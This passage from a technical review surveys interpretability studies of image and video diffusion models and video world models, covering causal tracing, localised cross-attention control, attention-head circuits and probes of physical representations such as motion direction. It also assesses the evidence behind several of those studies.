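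In the UNet, many layers could restore the image, but which layers did so depended on the attribute. The first self-attention layer restored style but not objects, colours or actions. A cross-attention layer in the middle of the network restored only actions. In the text encoder, a single state, the output of the first self-attention layer at the subject's last token, restored all four attributes.

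Changing one matrix in the layer identified through tracing removed a style or an object, but the same edit failed in the other eleven self-attention layers. Tracing was therefore a better guide to editing here than Hase and colleagues found it to be in language models.

Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024), in *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, repeated the tracing on newer models and found exceptions. In SD-XL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion, only about 5 per cent of the layers were causal. No layer had a strong effect in the UNet of another model, DeepFloyd. The single causal state in the text encoder appeared only in models that rely on one CLIP encoder. SD-XL combines two, and DeepFloyd uses a language model called T5. The contrast between a distributed UNet and a localised text encoder therefore holds only in some image diffusion models.

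### Where the prompt takes effect

The same paper also uses a second method, LocoGen, which gives a few neighbouring cross-attention layers a different prompt from the rest. If most layers receive "in the style of Van Gogh", two receive a neutral phrase, and the style disappears, those two layers control the style. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, two layers were enough for style and another two for objects. In SD-XL, three of the 70 cross-attention layers controlled style and five controlled objects. DeepFloyd was again an exception, because the controlling layers changed with the prompt. For example, they were in different places for the British monarch and the US president.

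Tracing and LocoGen give different results for the same networks because they test different things. Tracing restores one layer at a time, so it misses pairs of layers that work only together. It also covers every kind of layer, including those that help draw a style once the network has identified which style to draw. LocoGen finds only the layers where the network must receive the text, and these can be few even when many layers carry out the instruction.

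Localised control of this kind also occurs in transformers. In *Precise Parameter Localization for Textual Generation in Diffusion Models*, Staniszewski and Cywiński (2025) studied the text in generated images, such as the lettering on a sign. By patching attention activations, they found that less than 1 per cent of a model's parameters, all in attention layers, influence which words appear. This held for the UNets of SD-XL and DeepFloyd and for the transformer in Stable Diffusion 3.

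Transformers vary in how narrowly they localise other content. In *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025) ranked the blocks of three models by how much the relevant words added to the image vectors. They then gave the top-ranked blocks a neutral prompt, such as one with "a character" in place of "the Batman". The important blocks formed a narrow group in SANA but were more scattered in PixArt-α. In FLUX, withholding the words from a given number of blocks removed celebrities and copyrighted characters more effectively than animals.

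The number of blocks needed varied even within PixArt-α, depending on the artist. Four were enough to remove the styles of about 80 per cent of those tested, but Van Gogh's took around twelve. Zarei and colleagues attribute the differences between models to architecture, but the models also have different text encoders and training histories, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of architecture.

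### A circuit for placing two objects

These studies show where information enters a network but not what the network does with it. Wang, Fan and Pan (2026), in *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, traced a computation. They trained small diffusion transformers to draw two coloured shapes from prompts such as "red square above and to the left of blue circle". They changed only the text encoder, keeping the architecture, loss and images the same. One version used T5, in which each token's vector reflects the whole sentence. Another gave every token a fixed random vector plus a code for its position, so no vector carried information about the other words.

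With random vectors, the network places the first object in two steps:

1. A relation head in layer 2 compares the position codes of the image with the relation word. For "above", its attention is strongest at the top of the picture and fades towards the bottom. The head writes a tag into the positions where the first object belongs.
2. An object head in layer 4 responds to the tag. Tagged positions attend to the first object's shape word, and the head copies the shape to them.

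Blocking the relation head's attention to relation words lowered the share of correct placements from 67 to 33 per cent. Blocking the object head's attention to shape words lowered shape accuracy from 90 to 76 per cent. The same intervention on other heads had little effect. To test the link between the two heads, the researchers fed the relation head's output into the object head along with the position codes. Positions carrying this tag attended to "square", but hardly did so without it. Relation heads also formed in two smaller models but not in the smallest, which placed objects correctly only about 5 per cent of the time.

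The circuit resembles induction in outline, but the tag marks a region of the picture instead of identifying the previous token.

The T5 version solved the task differently. Hiding the relation words from the network made little difference, because T5 had already mixed their meaning into other tokens. Hiding the second shape word cut shape and placement accuracy by about 50 per cent. The researchers estimated which part of that word's vector represents the relation. When they changed that part from "lower left" to "lower right", the object moved accordingly and kept its shape and colour.

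Both networks have the same architecture and training objective, so these two factors alone do not determine the circuit, and the form of the input also matters. The networks share part of the algorithm. The T5 version also has one or two heads that turn the relation into a gradient across the picture, but they take the relation from a different token.

The difference also affects behaviour. Adding "the" before the second object barely changed the random-vector model's placement accuracy, which was 86 per cent with the extra word and 84 without it. The T5 model's accuracy fell from 81 to 50 per cent, presumably because the extra word altered the one vector it relies on. In PixArt-Sigma, a large pretrained model, the researchers found a few heads associated with spatial relations. That model drew only 8 of 30 object pairs with any real success, so it is a poor test of whether large models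 learn the same circuit.

### Comparing circuits for real and synthetic faces

Roy (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Diffusion Models*, makes broader claims on weaker evidence. The study compares how a UNet with added attention layers processes 2,000 computer-generated faces and 2,000 photographs of celebrities, and concludes that real faces require more complex circuits. Its measure of complexity is the product of the standard deviation, range and sparsity of a layer's activations. Over five training runs, the ratio of real to synthetic complexity averaged 1.01, with a standard deviation of 0.11 and a range from 0.82 to 1.15. The direction of the difference therefore depends on the random starting weights. The low p-values reported elsewhere in the paper don't change this, because a difference can be consistent within one trained network and reversed in another.

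Roy also labels eight attention heads with functions such as edge detection and texture analysis, based mainly on how concentrated each head's attention is and when it is active. The ablations removed whole groups of layers, and Roy acknowledges not testing heads individually. Removing the middle layers raised the error by 154 per cent and removing the early encoder layers raised it by 24 per cent, though the abstract gives a range of 26 to 128 per cent. These figures show that some layers matter more than others, but they do not identify a circuit that one could look for elsewhere.

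### Motion planning in a video diffusion model

Video diffusion transformers also contain attention heads with distinct roles. *Controlling Motion Transfer in Diffusion Transformers via Attention Heads* (2026) uses attention patterns to distinguish temporal heads, which follow motion from frame to frame, from spatial heads, which relate patches within a frame. In *Why Do Video Diffusion Models Violate Physics?* (2026), Li, Wang and colleagues also ran ablations in Wan2.1, an open video model, mostly using one prompt about a falling and bouncing basketball.

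The ball's path takes shape within about the first five of 50 denoising steps. At first, each frame has several candidate regions for the ball, and then only one remains. The researchers scored each cross-attention head by how quickly its attention settled on the final path and by its estimated effect on the model's output along that path. Disabling the small group of heads that scored high on both made the path collapse. Disabling heads that affected the output but showed no clear path had little effect on the motion. Some heads that clearly followed the path also contributed very little, so an attention pattern alone was not enough to show that a head mattered, as Sabry and Belz found with induction heads.

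The separation is less clean in the first two layers. Some heads there scored low on both measures, but the ball stopped moving when the researchers disabled them along with the rest of the low-scoring group. Li and colleagues suggest that these heads help start the motion.

### Where physical information becomes readable

Video predictors allow a more direct comparison of training objectives. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (Joseph, Garrido and colleagues, 2026) examines two families of video transformers. V-JEPA 2 learns by predicting latent representations, and VideoMAE-v2 learns by reconstructing masked pixels. The researchers trained linear probes on each layer to distinguish possible from impossible events in IntPhys, a set of rendered scenes. In the impossible videos, an object might vanish behind a screen or a cube might turn into a cone.

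In all three sizes of V-JEPA 2, probe accuracy was near chance in the early layers and rose sharply to between 85 and 95 per cent about a third of the way through the network. It peaked in the middle layers and declined towards the output. The largest VideoMAE-v2 model showed a similar transition, but the smaller versions did not show it reliably.

To test which physical quantities appear at this depth, the researchers made videos of a single ball rolling in one of eight directions at one of seven speeds. Probes could read speed and the magnitude of acceleration from the earliest layers, but could read motion direction reliably only from the transition onward. Before the transition, information about direction was tied to particular places in the frame. Afterwards, a probe could read it from individual patches, and a probe trained on one half of the frame also worked on the other. Detecting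 shuffled frames followed the same pattern across layers, but counting objects and classifying images did not. The transition therefore seems specific to tasks that depend on the order of events.

Two different objectives thus led to similar organisation by depth, though both require the model to predict something about the missing parts of a video. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (Esmati, Nath and colleagues, 2026) offers a more distant comparison, with three video diffusion models. Activations for real videos came from running the generation process backwards from the finished video towards noise. Physical plausibility was again most readable at intermediate depth. Reading it from the VAE's compressed video gave only chance accuracy. Because that compressed video is the diffusion model's only source of information about the scene, the information must be present there in some form, and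 the transformer makes it linearly readable.

Esmati and colleagues report an average accuracy of 81 per cent for the diffusion model Wan and 71 per cent for the large version of V-JEPA 2. These figures are averaged over layers as well as tests. If the first third of V-JEPA 2's layers is near chance, those layers lower its average, so the gap does not show that its best layers are worse. The agreement about depth is more useful for comparing training objectives, though it concerns what a probe can read and not how the networks compute it.

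### The code for motion direction

Joseph and colleagues found that V-JEPA 2 represents motion direction with many neurons at once. Most neurons in the MLP blocks at the end of the transition respond to direction, and their activations follow a smooth curve:

y = β₀ + β₁ cos θ + β₂ sin θ,

where θ is the direction of motion. Each neuron has a preferred direction, and together these preferences cover the full circle. A single neuron is ambiguous, since one that prefers 90 degrees is equally active at 60 and 120, but several neurons together determine the angle. The code is therefore distributed.

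The researchers also measured how many dimensions the code occupies. They trained a probe for direction, removed the dimensions it used from the activations, and trained another on what was left. Roughly 40 to 50 such features were readable at the transition and up to 80 near the output. They also tried to change the direction by altering activations along the probes' axes, and checked the result with a new probe trained on other videos. Without steering, the new probe's reading was on average 83 degrees from the target. Steering with one to five probes left an error above 50 degrees, and steering with 20 reduced it to 12. Each probe covers two dimensions, one for the sine and one for the cosine, so steering with 20 required coordinated changes in about 40 dimensions.

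Joseph and colleagues contrast this with language models, in which a single vector can often change a behaviour. The contrast depends partly on the method. Researchers often steer language models by adding the difference between the average activations for two conditions. Adding the difference between "up" and "right" to activations for "right" would shift any linear probe's average output from its value for "right" to its value for "up". With eight directions of motion, all such differences fit into at most seven dimensions. The experiment shows that direction can be read from many separate combinations of neurons, so altering only a few of them leaves other copies intact. It doesn't show that every method of steering needs dozens of dimensions. It also doesn't show that V-JEPA 2's own predictions change, because the outcome was a probe's reading of the altered activations.

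The researchers then tested whether the model uses direction to judge plausibility, as a physics engine would reuse a stored velocity. They compared the dimensions used by the direction probes with those used by the plausibility probes. The average angle between the two subspaces was about 70 to 75 degrees over most of the network. In one layer, the direction probes occupied 128 of 1,024 dimensions and captured 13.1 per cent of the plausibility subspace, close to the 12.5 per cent that a random subspace of that size would capture. Speed also overlapped with plausibility at chance level.

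Joseph and colleagues conclude that the model has a separate representation for each task. However, a probe's weights also depend on the irrelevant variation in its training data it has to cancel out, and the direction probes were trained on videos of rolling balls, the plausibility probes on IntPhys scenes. Training two direction probes on different kinds of video would show how much overlap to expect when both probes target the same variable.

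### Local attention in the middle layers

Direction and plausibility occupy different dimensions, but they may depend on some of the same computation. At the transition, some attention heads begin to focus on patches that are close together in space and time, while others attend to more distant patches. To test whether this local attention matters, Joseph and colleagues blocked attention between nearby patches of V-JEPA 2, only in the layers around the transition. A clip has eight time steps, each with a grid of 14 by 14 patches. The table gives the share of variation in direction that a probe could explain (R²) and the accuracy on IntPhys and on ImageNet, a set of still images.

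| Blocked attention | Direction (R²) | IntPhys | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 78.3% | 33.7% |
| Within 3 patches | 0.95 | 67.2% | 33.3% |
| Within 7 patches | 0.93 | 62.2% | 33.5% |
| Within 1 time step | 0.94 | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Within 3 time steps | 0.83 | 51.9% | 30.3% |
| Within 3 patches and within 1 time step | 0.14 | 61.7% | 33.1% |

The last row is the best evidence that direction depends on local attention. Direction is nearly lost, even though every patch can still attend to more than half of the clip and image classification is almost unaffected. Blocking either kind of local attention alone has little effect on direction, so one can apparently make up for the other. Blocking three time steps is a cruder intervention because patches in the middle of the clip can then attend to only one of the eight time steps. The fall on IntPhys to near chance may therefore come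 from losing most attention across time.

The two tasks also respond differently. Blocking three time steps destroys performance on IntPhys but leaves direction mostly readable, while the combined intervention damages direction much more. Both tasks need local attention, but perhaps different parts of it. The researchers blocked connections in every head of the chosen layers, so the results don't identify particular heads. Blocking the same connections in other layers would help show how special these layers are.

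Even with these limits, the study shows that distributed representation and localised computation can coexist. Direction is spread over most neurons in a layer, but whether it becomes readable depends on a particular kind of attention in a particular part of the network. A network can therefore look distributed to researchers who study its representations and fairly modular to those who ablate its connections. Both findings come from V-JEPA 2, because the researchers did not steer VideoMAE-v2 or block its attention. So far, the study shows a match between the two training objectives only in the depth at which information appears.

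*Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (2026) reports a compatible result for a model with a different objective, a 12-layer video transformer trained for classification. The study used activation patching with pairs of videos that receive the same correct label but show different outcomes. It found that attention mainly gathered the evidence about the outcome and MLP blocks combined it. In V-JEPA 2, the neurons tuned to direction are also in MLP blocks, at the end of the layers where local attention appears.

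### Concept vectors and discrete symbols

Alam (2026), in *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors*, tried to steer a pixel-reconstruction model, the 12-layer VideoMAE-base. Alam trained a probe to tell possible from impossible IntPhys videos and added the probe's weight vector v to the activations of every patch:

h′ = h + αv.

A positive α drove the layer-5 probe's estimated probability that a video was impossible to 1, and a negative α drove it to 0. This does not establish control over the model's physical judgement, because adding a probe's weight vector to its own input always raises the probe's score. The study also reports that the vector had no effect when added in layers 6 to 11, and presents this as evidence that physics is localised earlier. Those layers come after the probe, so changes there could not have affected its score. The only informative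 result is that the vector still worked when added in layers 0 to 4, which shows that the change survives the processing between those layers and the probe.

Alam's probe results differ from those for the larger models. Accuracy was already 69.8 per cent in layer 0 and 70.1 per cent in layer 5, so there was no sharp transition, consistent with Joseph and colleagues' finding that the smaller VideoMAE-v2 models lack a reliable one. Removing two or three probe directions brought accuracy close to chance, whereas V-JEPA 2 required removing about 20. This difference does not necessarily mean that the pixel objective gives a simpler code, because a probe that starts at 70 per cent has much less accuracy to lose, and the two models also differ in size and training data. The angle between the plausibility vector and motion direction was 90 degrees, which is typical of unrelated vectors in a 768-dimensional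 space.

In *Probing the Latent World*, Liu (2026) looked for discrete structure in V-JEPA 2. A small quantiser replaced each of the frozen encoder's vectors with the nearest of eight learned symbols, five of which were used regularly. Liu then compared the symbols for pairs of human actions chosen to differ in one respect, such as the angle of a grasp or the timing of a movement. The symbol frequencies differed significantly in all three comparisons, but a symbol carried only 0.036 to 0.117 bits of information about which group a video came from. Liu compares this with a maximum of 3 bits for eight symbols, but a symbol can convey at most 1 bit about which of two equally common groups a video belongs to.

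Liu concludes that different actions share a common core in V-JEPA 2 and differ by degree, without sharp boundaries. That fits a distributed code, but the set of symbols is so coarse that it would discard many distinctions even if the encoder made them sharply. Videos of different actions also differ in their objects and backgrounds, not only in the action. The method also cannot show whether single coordinates have a meaning, because rotating the whole latent space changes neither the nearest symbol nor the latent-prediction loss.
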